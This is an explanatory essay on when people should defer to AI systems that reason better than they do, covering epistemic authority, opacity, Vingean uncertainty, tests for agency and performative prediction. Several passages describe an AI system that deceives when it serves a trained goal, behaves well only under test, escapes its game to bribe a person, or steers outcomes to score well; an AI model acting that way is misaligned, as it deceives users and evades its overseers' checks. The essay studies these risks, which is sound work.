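# Epistemic authority and independent human judgement when machines reason better than people

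## What it means to rely on a machine that reasons better than you

An epistemic authority is a source you recognise as much better placed than you to get the truth about some subject. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief.) For most of history these sources were other people, but some are now artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Suppose a doctor examines a lung scan and concludes that a small shadow is harmless. An AI system with a better record than hers on similar scans gives a high probability of cancer. She looks again and still sees nothing to worry about, and she cannot follow how the system reached its number. A biopsy would hurt the patient and carry some risk. What should she believe?

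She could order the biopsy as a precaution while still thinking the shadow harmless, or she could change her mind. Even if she rightly changes it, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, would deny that she now knows the patient has cancer. They assume that knowledge requires "safety", which means roughly that the belief could not easily have been false, and they hold that a doctor who relies on an opaque system when the stakes are high does not meet that condition. One can accept this and still think she ought to believe the system, since doctors routinely act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

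Philosophers have only begun to organise such questions into a field. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, added to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in October, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs, where the justification would come from, and whether AI can give people understanding as well as knowledge. The entry opens with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold won the field's regular prediction contest in 2018. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate, as far as comparisons with data can show. Given that record, Beisbart thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing the next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. This case is easier than the doctor's because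 hardly anyone has a rival opinion about how a given protein folds, whereas the doctor has an opinion about the shadow.

### What makes a source an authority

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of a recognised epistemic authority. A source is such an authority for a person in a particular domain, at a particular time and relative to a particular epistemic goal, if two conditions hold. The person must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help them reach that goal in the domain. The source must also have this ability because it is in a substantially better position in that domain than the person.

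In the doctor's case, A is the system, S is the doctor, D is lung scans and G is a correct diagnosis. If the doctor were the best chest radiologist in the country, the system might no longer be an authority for her. If the goal were to understand why the shadow formed, a system that outputs only a probability would be little help to anyone. Time matters because a reliable source can become unreliable. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, borrows the example of a reliable doctor who one day asks you to take 4,000 pills a day. A software update could do the same damage overnight. The gap in reliability also has to be large enough. Jäger would not normally call a source that is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, although Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, allows that a fairly small gap may count when a lot is at stake.

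Someone can be your authority, in Jäger's sense, without being an expert. An expert meets an absolute standard of competence in a domain, however much you know about it yourself. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's influential account, which Jäger discusses, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people have, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. A grandmother who explains to her grandson how fish breathe is his authority on the matter without being an expert on fish. A brilliant specialist who can't or won't help you is an expert but not your authority.

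Authority over belief also differs from the power to command. A fire chief has both, because she knows more about fires and the town gave her the right to issue orders for that reason. If the hospital orders our doctor to follow the system's output, she has a reason to schedule the biopsy, but the order by itself gives her no reason to think the shadow is cancer.

Persuasiveness is harder to distinguish from authority, because a persuasive source and a competent one can feel the same to the person relying on them. Jäger divides incompetent people whom others believe into quacks, who sincerely believe they are competent, and charlatans, who don't. In 2021 an Austrian politician recommended products containing ivermectin, mainly a deworming drug for livestock, against Covid-19. People rushed to pharmacies, and the media reported serious poisonings.

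With chatbots, the confusion also arises because many of them display something that looks like reasoning, the "chain of thought" that a model generates before its final answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) worry that this display invites users to credit the system with a mind, and then with a mind better than their own, even though the text may not match the process that produced the answer. They concede that the display does not necessarily make people defer more, and they describe their evidence that such misreadings are displacing human judgement as anecdotal. Their distinction between a fluent explanation and a good record still holds.

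Competence is not enough either. Jäger considers experts who know their field but systematically deceive the people who depend on them. He counts them as false authorities and adds the condition that a source's abilities must show up reliably in its dealings with the people it is supposed to help. For machines, this may be the condition that matters most. A system could be extremely accurate on every test and still output falsehoods in the few cases where a falsehood serves some goal it acquired in training.

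### Deference, opacity and independent judgement

To defer is to believe something because a source says it, not because of your own assessment of the evidence. Deference is narrower than reliance. As *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out, laypeople can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. If the system marks a spot on the scan, and the doctor looks there and recognises a tumour she had missed, she has relied on the system but not deferred to it. Philosophers disagree about whether deference means replacing your own reasons with the authority's verdict, called preemption, or adding the verdict to those reasons.

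Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński concluded that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet would do and told him to go another way. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor gave no reason. He climbed into his own plane and set off, and Bocheński eventually followed.

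A system is opaque, as the instructor was, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that this depends on whether the person who has to decide can survey the steps in time. So the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or opaque now and clear next year. Bocheński could presumably have learned his instructor's reasons after landing, but with a large neural network there may be nobody who can explain the result. Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce certain outputs.

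An independent judgement is one that a person forms without first seeing the machine's answer. The doctor's first reading of the scan was independent. Her second reached the same conclusion but wasn't independent, because by then she knew the system's output and may have been looking for the cancer, or for reasons to dismiss it. Independence only keeps her from copying the machine's mistakes. She can still be wrong, and can even make the same mistake as the machine, since one blurred image can mislead both.

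### How a machine differs from a human expert

A human expert normally believes what she tells you and intends you to take her word for it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, observes that most accounts of testimony require such an intention, and that present AI systems probably have none. Read strictly, those accounts imply that a machine cannot testify, and so cannot be an authority in the conventional sense. A wider definition, which Bell attributes to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, avoids this result by counting as an authority anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that you should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. Bell prefers to keep the existing concepts and treat the machine as if it were a human testifier, except where a difference between the two clearly matters to the question.

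Other objections concern expertise. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) holds that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, so high accuracy cannot make a machine an expert. It allows that a person who has successfully made the system part of her own practice can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think a machine can be a source of authority without being an expert, and doubt that being a scientific instrument rules out being an expert. Much of this dispute is about words. Jäger uses "source" broadly enough to cover AI systems, and leaves open whether their authority derives from that of people. On any of these views, the doctor is still contradicted by a source with a better record than hers.

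The lack of a person behind an AI's output has practical consequences. A human expert who gets things wrong can lose her reputation or her licence, and Bell lists this exposure to consequences among the human traits with no counterpart in AI. Some philosophers of science go further and worry that research depends on trust between colleagues who can answer for their share of the work, whereas nobody can answer for everything a neural network learned in training. *Of opaque oracles* argues that dependence on AI raises no new problem here, and offers AlphaFold 2 as the counterexample. That seems right for protein structures, where laboratories can measure the real shape and compare it with the prediction, but it is less reassuring where no such comparison is available.

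The evidence is mixed on whether machines make different mistakes from people. *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (2026) describes a project that used language models to turn digitised cards and documents into library records. Human cataloguers often make systematic errors, but the models invented information inconsistently from one record to the next, which made their errors harder to find and fix. By contrast, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that when language models got reasoning tasks wrong, they made the various kinds of error in proportions similar to people's. Lange raises the related concern that an AI system shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn the user. This is too strong for chatbots, which can and do express doubt, but users need to know whether they express it in the cases where they are wrong.

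AI systems also differ from human experts in that they can be copied. An outstanding radiologist can see only so many patients, so her blind spots affect only them. Millions of people can consult the same AI system on the same day, and every copy has the same faults. Switching to a competitor may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and subtracting the same outcome from any two imperfect forecasters' predictions produces some correlation. Copying also makes AI systems easier to test than radiologists. A hospital can run an exact copy of the system on ten thousand old scans before trusting it with a new one.

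### Better at what?

As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis. In forecasting, the best systems are about level with the best human forecasters. In persuasion experiments, AI systems have changed more minds than practised human persuaders. These results vary by task, so they do not show that machines now reason better than people at everything.

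The same systems still fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people who tried the original version of each question. But the prompts came in families of four close variants, and when a model had to get all four right on four attempts each, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%.

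If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The models did much better, so their failures must cluster in particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from failures of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because earlier models had failed them and because a failure would look absurd, so the test does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. It does show that a source can beat the average person overall and still make mistakes where nobody would think to check.

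Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the standard deviation σ of human scores:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since overtaken by newer ones, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. Morris and colleagues call the spread of these scores a model's jaggedness index, and it fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. They note that two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method. People are also better at some tasks than others, so the index measures only how a model's pattern of strengths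 and weaknesses differs from theirs. A machine that beat people by the same wide margin at everything, as in the popular imagination, would have an index of zero.

"Reasons better than you" has to mean better in some domain, at some time, for some purpose. Jäger's definition already treats authority this way. The doctor's system may read lung scans better than she does but be very bad at detecting that a scan belongs to a different patient.

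When a system reasons better than people do, the first question is what they can learn by observing it, including whether they could distinguish a highly accurate system that controls outcomes from an agent they cannot predict. Nothing the doctor's system outputs can change whether the shadow is cancer, but a forecast that a bank will collapse can help cause the collapse if depositors believe it. What people can observe determines what could justify treating a system as an authority, because a justification has to start from something they have access to, such as a record of past answers, an argument or a proof. The limits of that justification in turn determine what independent human judgement is for. People may still catch errors the machine misses where the case for deference is weak, but where it is strong their judgement may add nothing to accuracy, and anyone who wants to keep it will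 need another reason.

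## What people can tell about a system whose moves they cannot predict

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A casual player facing the same machine could predict that it would win, but she couldn't reliably predict its next move. If she could, she would be as good as Deep Blue, since she could play whatever she expected it to play in her position.

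People who study AI risk call this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what an agent will do but confident about the outcome. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety ideas, restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In those domains, the stronger someone thinks a program is, the surer she is that it will win and the less sure she is of its next move.

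The prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game is vague but informative. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* points out that it covers a vast number of possible final positions and that a vast number of others would prove it false.

Instead of Deep Blue, the observer could face a player that chooses moves at random, using her own probabilities. If a position has 20 legal moves that all look equally reasonable to her, she gives each of them 5%, and the random player picks each with that probability. Move by move, she has the same expectations of both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to do no better than she would. If Deep Blue seems to throw away a knight, she should suspect that the move helps it in a way she has missed, whereas if the random player does the same, she should expect to beat it sooner.

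A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't give two players the same probabilities for every move but different chances of winning, because multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of a whole game. The casual player avoids the contradiction only because she can't trace where all those moves lead. Her 5% for each move is well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will happen, but it would be a bad price for a bet. A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay about the same puzzle, notes that the only safe policy against someone who may know more than you is to refuse some bets.

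### What seven wins show

Suppose the observer watches a hidden player take on a weak opponent. The player is either the engine, which beats this opponent in 99% of games, or the random player, which beats it in 50%. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds in favour of the engine by the probability of what she sees if the player is the engine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the player is random.

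For each move the ratio is 5% divided by 5%, which is 1. After forty moves she has multiplied her odds by 1 forty times and learned nothing. For each win the ratio is 0.99 / 0.50 = 1.98, and after seven straight wins it is

1.98⁷ ≈ 119

If she began with even odds, she should now be 99.2% confident that she is watching the engine. If she began by thinking that one hidden player in a thousand is an engine, she should be about 11% confident. A single loss would be strong evidence that she is not watching the engine, because the engine loses only one game in a hundred. Seven wins and a loss would leave the ratio at about 2.4 to 1. These figures assume that the games are independent and that she has the two winning rates right.

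In a discussion preserved in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that coins show the same pattern. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that a long run will be close to half heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. The reader is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable total don't prove intelligence. But chance alone produces about half heads, whereas a random player wins seven games out of seven less than 1% of the time. Only that improbable result is evidence of skill, and the unpredictability of the moves adds nothing to it.

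An observer with better tools can also learn from the moves. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that gives each legal move a probability based on the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves. According to *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, observers learn much more about a player who repeatedly picks the computer's top-rated move from many nearly equal ones than about a player who finds a move that is clearly best. In one case, however, the method left only six informative moves. Four matched the computer's choice and two were clear mistakes, which was no better than chance. The method also needs a reference program good enough to grade the player. Observers have no such program for a system stronger than anything else available, so they have to go back to counting results.

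### Why a deterministic machine can surprise people

A deterministic program always gives the same output from the same starting state and input. A commenter on Arbital's entry asks why, then, nobody could predict Deep Blue by working through its calculations on paper. In principle somebody could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who managed one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of that search. A program with no randomness can therefore be unpredictable to a person if it does more computing than they can do before the move arrives.

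The commenter wonders whether this makes Deep Blue better than people or merely faster. The distinction makes little difference to an opponent who has to reply before her clock runs out. Another computer running an exact copy could predict the move, which is why Arbital says that people can't predict such moves "without machine aid". But users of the leading commercial AI models don't have copies, and many of those models add randomness when generating text, so a copy would also need the same random numbers.

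People can't judge a system's ability by how much it surprises them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but a program that is less competent than people overall can also surprise them by searching options they find hard to think about. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this second kind.

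Superior intelligence doesn't always produce surprise, either. A casual player can't foresee all of Deep Blue's options on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the game stays closed. He imagines a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

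### The target has to come first

The seven wins counted as evidence because the observer knew beforehand what the engine was supposed to achieve. Suppose instead that she doesn't know what the hidden player wants. It may want to win, to lose, or to win some games and lose others. Seven games can produce 128 sequences of wins and losses. She sees win, loss, loss, win, win, loss, win, and then says the player intended exactly that sequence. Her theory gives the sequence a probability of 1, compared with 1/128 for a player who wins half the time by luck, so she seems to have evidence of 128 to 1 that the player controls the results.

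But she could have said the same about any other sequence. If she had listed all 128 possible intentions in advance and treated them as equally likely, the one that fits would have started with 1/128 of her belief in a controller, which exactly cancels the advantage it gains by fitting the results. So at this point she cannot tell a player with total control over the results and a strange plan from an erratic one.

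If the next seven games then produce the same sequence, she has named the target in advance, so this time the figure of 128 to 1 is valid. An unknown goal therefore delays the inference but doesn't rule it out, provided the goal stays the same and the situation repeats. However, many of the outcomes people care about most happen only once. A system that publishes forecasts does name its targets in advance, but a run of correct forecasts may mean that it is causing the outcomes rather than foreseeing them.

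Some researchers conclude that agency depends on the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe that a broken thermostat which always sets the temperature to 20°C perfectly fits the goal of doing so. Any behaviour is consistent with a goal under which every outcome is worth zero. Observers therefore need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze where every path leads into a black hole. Wandering at random would get the mouse there as well as any other method, so its behaviour can't show whether it wanted to reach the black hole.

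*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the opposite view, that if treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, this is at least good evidence that it is an agent. This dispute is about what agency is, and observers can make progress without settling it. For example, a prediction that White will win the game is right or wrong whichever theory of White's goals is correct.

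### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that people can predict a system from its physical workings or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted on them rationally. He called the second method the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between them into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that links inputs to outputs. They describe an "agent" by a goal, and assume that the system usually, though not always, picks one of the best actions for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible rules, and M_g its probability averaged over the candidate goals. Starting from even odds,

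P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured "device". When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. It still favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. After 100 random moves, the result was 92% device and 8% agent. Neither description predicted those moves well, so the 92% means only that "device" predicted them slightly better.

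In one case studied by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. When agents were limited to one fixed goal, "device" fitted the path far better than "agent". When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, "agent" fitted the same path better by an enormous margin. An observer whose list of possible goals omits the real one can likewise mistake a much more powerful, purposeful system for an erratic or mechanical one.

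To run the test, an observer needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a model of its environment, a list of candidate goals and the best action for each goal at every step. A computer can work out the best actions for a small grid, but nobody can supply them for a chess player stronger than any available program. The calculation with seven wins avoids this problem by using only results, but it works only for a single goal known in advance. The doctor with the lung scan has less information than Orseau and colleagues had. She sees her own patients' scans and the system's outputs for them, and may know little about what its training rewarded.

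### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the agent-or-device comparison looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so the comparison could mistake it for an agent, even though the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently.

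Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, 0.30. The experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, and sees whether it starts heading left. In another round she puts the cheese back and makes the mouse slip the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese should head left again, so as to slide right.

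Further experiments show what the mouse values for its own sake. The experimenter can deliver cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If it keeps adjusting, it may simply like the right-hand square.

An ordinary thermostat fails this causal test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts, but the finished system usually doesn't. Deep Blue would presumably fail too, since it would have kept checkmating its opponents if the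 organisers had secretly decided that checkmate loses. Yet a system that fails the test can be extremely good at controlling outcomes under the conditions it was built for, as Deep Blue was when it beat Kasparov.

To run the test, an experimenter must be able to change the consequences of the system's actions, let the system learn about the change, and watch what it does afterwards. She must also choose the right variables. If she leaves out the real goal, the procedure will label some of that goal's causes as goals instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure can find an agent in one model of a situation but not in another, essentially equivalent model, because only the first has extra variables for how each part works. The paper instead proposes a graded measure, based on how well one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

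Ordinary users can't run this kind of experiment on most AI systems. The doctor can't make cancer harmless for a month to see whether the system's outputs change. Someone using a chatbot can tell it that the stakes are different, but this changes only the chatbot's input, not the actual stakes.

### Looking beyond behaviour

Even someone who knows a system's goal and has watched everything it has done may not know what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for systems that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 works for 40% of the patients it has seen and treatment 1 for 60%, and the AI has learned these effects correctly. It then meets patients who are taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.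 The old data are consistent with two models of the disease, which disagree about these new patients:

| Model of the disease | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose. The outcome is uncertain too, because if the first model is true and the AI has learned the second, it will choose treatment 0 and help only one patient in five. Vingean confidence in the result therefore depends on both the observer knowing the system's goal and the system understanding the new situation. In some cases observers can at least rule out an action, especially when the new condition was already common in the old data.

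Experiments can reveal some of what observation misses. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that must choose between two treatments when a hidden factor determines which one works. The experimenter sets how often the factor is present and notes when the agent switches treatments. Suppose the agent believes that treatment B cures half of all patients and that treatment A cures nobody without the factor. If it switches to A once the factor is present in 60% of patients, it must believe that A cures five in six of those who have it, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. The experimenter can infer this only by knowing that the agent is trying to cure patients.

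Observers often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that people can work out what a dog believes about unattended food because they are fairly sure the dog wants it. They have much less idea what drives a language model has, if any, so many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. Goals may be easier to infer than beliefs. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), the motivations of agents navigating an environment could be inferred almost perfectly from observation, but their belief systems were identified less than half the time. The paper suggests asking agents to explain their decisions, which would help only if the explanations were honest.

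People can also look inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with openly available weights, move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wasted moves were towards the key. An observer might conclude that the model had a second goal, or only that the key distracted it.

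Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. This evidence lets a researcher ask whether a bad move made sense given the model's map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests aren't enough, partly because a system with bad goals could behave well during a test if it gained from doing so. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

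*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes measuring influence between a system and its surroundings in both directions, by intervening on the system to see how much its surroundings respond, then doing the reverse. This could reveal that a system has a lot of power over its surroundings before anyone has guessed its goal. But an erratic system with the same power might score just as highly as a purposeful one.

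### Can people know anything about a smarter mind?

People can know something about minds greater than ours, even if creating them would carry the world beyond human understanding, as Vinge expected. In the chess example, the casual player knows something definite and testable about Deep Blue. An observer might learn something even without knowing a system's goal. Explorers who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could reasonably guess that somebody had designed it to carry power efficiently, whatever the power was for.

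The reply works best in chess, where the rules fix what counts as winning and which moves are possible. Yudkowsky describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which the agent knows facts that people don't. Someone from the 11th century who saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or working example, wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house. People in that position can't set a low limit on what the agent might achieve, because they don't know all the rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists human psychology among the domains where this is likely, so a system that talks to people already works in one of them.

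More intelligence helps only where more searching leads to better solutions. If a problem has one good answer hidden among countless equally worthless ones, and nothing indicates which way to look, a superhuman system may do no better than a person. People can also predict what such a system won't miss more easily than what it will find. Arbital notes that a system at least as capable as human civilisation in every respect could use any tactic that a human can think of. So if an observer sees a way for it to reach its goal, she should assume that it has found that way too, and may have found a better one that she would not recognise.

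## How a predictor can be accurate because it controls the outcome

Suppose a rating agency announces that each small firm in some trade has a 50% chance of failing within a year. Lenders respond by raising their rates, suppliers start asking for cash in advance, and by the end of the year half of the firms have failed. The agency's forecast was accurate, but announcing it helped cause the failures.

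A prediction is performative when people's acting on it changes the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that this can make the prediction more or less likely to come true. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

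Suppose that when the agency announces a failure risk of f, the share of firms that actually fail is

0.1 + 0.8f

If the agency announces a risk of zero, 10% of the firms fail anyway. If it announces certain failure, lenders withdraw credit and 90% fail. When it announces a risk of f, the failure rate is 0.1 + 0.8f, which equals f only at f = 0.5. A forecast of 50% is therefore perfectly calibrated, but four in every ten firms fail that would have survived if the agency had announced zero.

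The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such feedback made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, has to touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal, so at least one correct public forecast exists. There may be several, and the proof doesn't show whether any of them leads to a good outcome.

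### Learning and steering

Machine learning has mostly assumed that the world stays the same whichever model people use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner drop the assumption and split a model's error into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use, θ the model that may replace it, and D(φ) the cases that arise while people are using φ. "Risk" is the average error of a model on a set of cases. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

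PR(θ), the performative risk, is the new model's error on the cases that arise once people are using it. The first term on the right is the error it would make if the world stayed as it was under the old model. A model can lower this term by picking up patterns that already exist, which is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the world's reaction to the new model, and lowering it is steering. The equation is always true, because the first and last terms on the right cancel. It is useful because it separates two ways a model can become more accurate, which we can't tell apart from a falling error rate alone.

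The agency example shows how much learning and steering can differ. Each firm is scored 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives, and error is the squared difference between that score and the forecast. While the agency announces 50%, its average error is 0.25. If it announced 0% and half of the firms still failed, its error would rise to 0.5, which is the first term. But announcing 0% cuts failures to 10%, so the error is actually 0.1 and the bracket is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The new forecast is much worse as learning, but steering more than makes up for that, and the error falls from 0.25 to 0.1.

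| Announced risk | Firms that fail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only calibrated forecast has the largest error of any the agency could announce. An agency that cared only about its score would choose one of the extremes, because outcomes there are easy to predict. The score would give it no reason to prefer a year in which 10% of firms fail to a year in which 90% do.

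Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the report can affect the outcome, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, the paper shows how to design scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, which matches what the forecaster believes after taking the report's influence into account. It also proves that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

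A developer who only learns from the data ends up at a different forecast. Suppose the agency starts by announcing a failure rate of zero. Its records show that 10% of firms failed, so it announces 10%, and then 18% fail. It announces 18%, and 24.4% fail. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%, where the agency stops because its records match its forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this point performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data that the model in use has produced, and they compare it to an echo chamber.

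Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that stability is easy to check with the data already in hand. Checking that a model is the best available requires knowing what would have happened under every other model. An agency that has settled at 50% has years of records in which half of the firms failed, and it cannot tell from them that the failure rate could have been 10%.

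### Why accuracy tests can't tell foresight from control

Stricter tests might not expose the agency. One such test, "multicalibration", requires forecasts to match observed frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall, for example among young firms, rural firms and firms with debts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can always find forecasts that pass such tests even when the forecasts influence the outcomes, and can do so about as efficiently as in ordinary machine learning. The learner doesn't need to know how people will react. It can, for example, publish a forecast, observe the outcome, and choose the next forecast so that past errors on similar cases cancel out.

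Perdomo then shows that this can be worth very little. In the example, an event's true probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast: a point higher if the forecaster announces 50% or less, and a point lower otherwise. No single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin between announcing 50% and announcing a tiny bit more is right on average, because the event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and 49% after the second. This forecaster will pass any test that treats almost equal forecasts almost alike. Yet the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from saying 50% about every toss of a fair coin. Announcing 0% or 100% every time would have cut the error to 0.01.

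A more general standard comes from Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. In some files the outcome is what really happened. In others, a computer has drawn it at random using the program's own probability, so that a patient with a 70% forecast has a 70% chance of appearing as a survivor. The program passes if, for every test A in some agreed collection,

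|P(A outputs 1 on real outcomes) − P(A outputs 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. In other words, the tests can hardly tell the real world from the one that the program describes.

The standard gets harder to meet as the board gets more access. At the first level, the board sees only files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the forecast for each patient, and passing is essentially the same as being multicalibrated. At the third, it can also query the program about patients who weren't in the sample, and at the fourth, it can read the code. Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that the third and fourth levels are much more demanding. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk-prediction tools, such as those used in courts, instead of showing them only old predictions.

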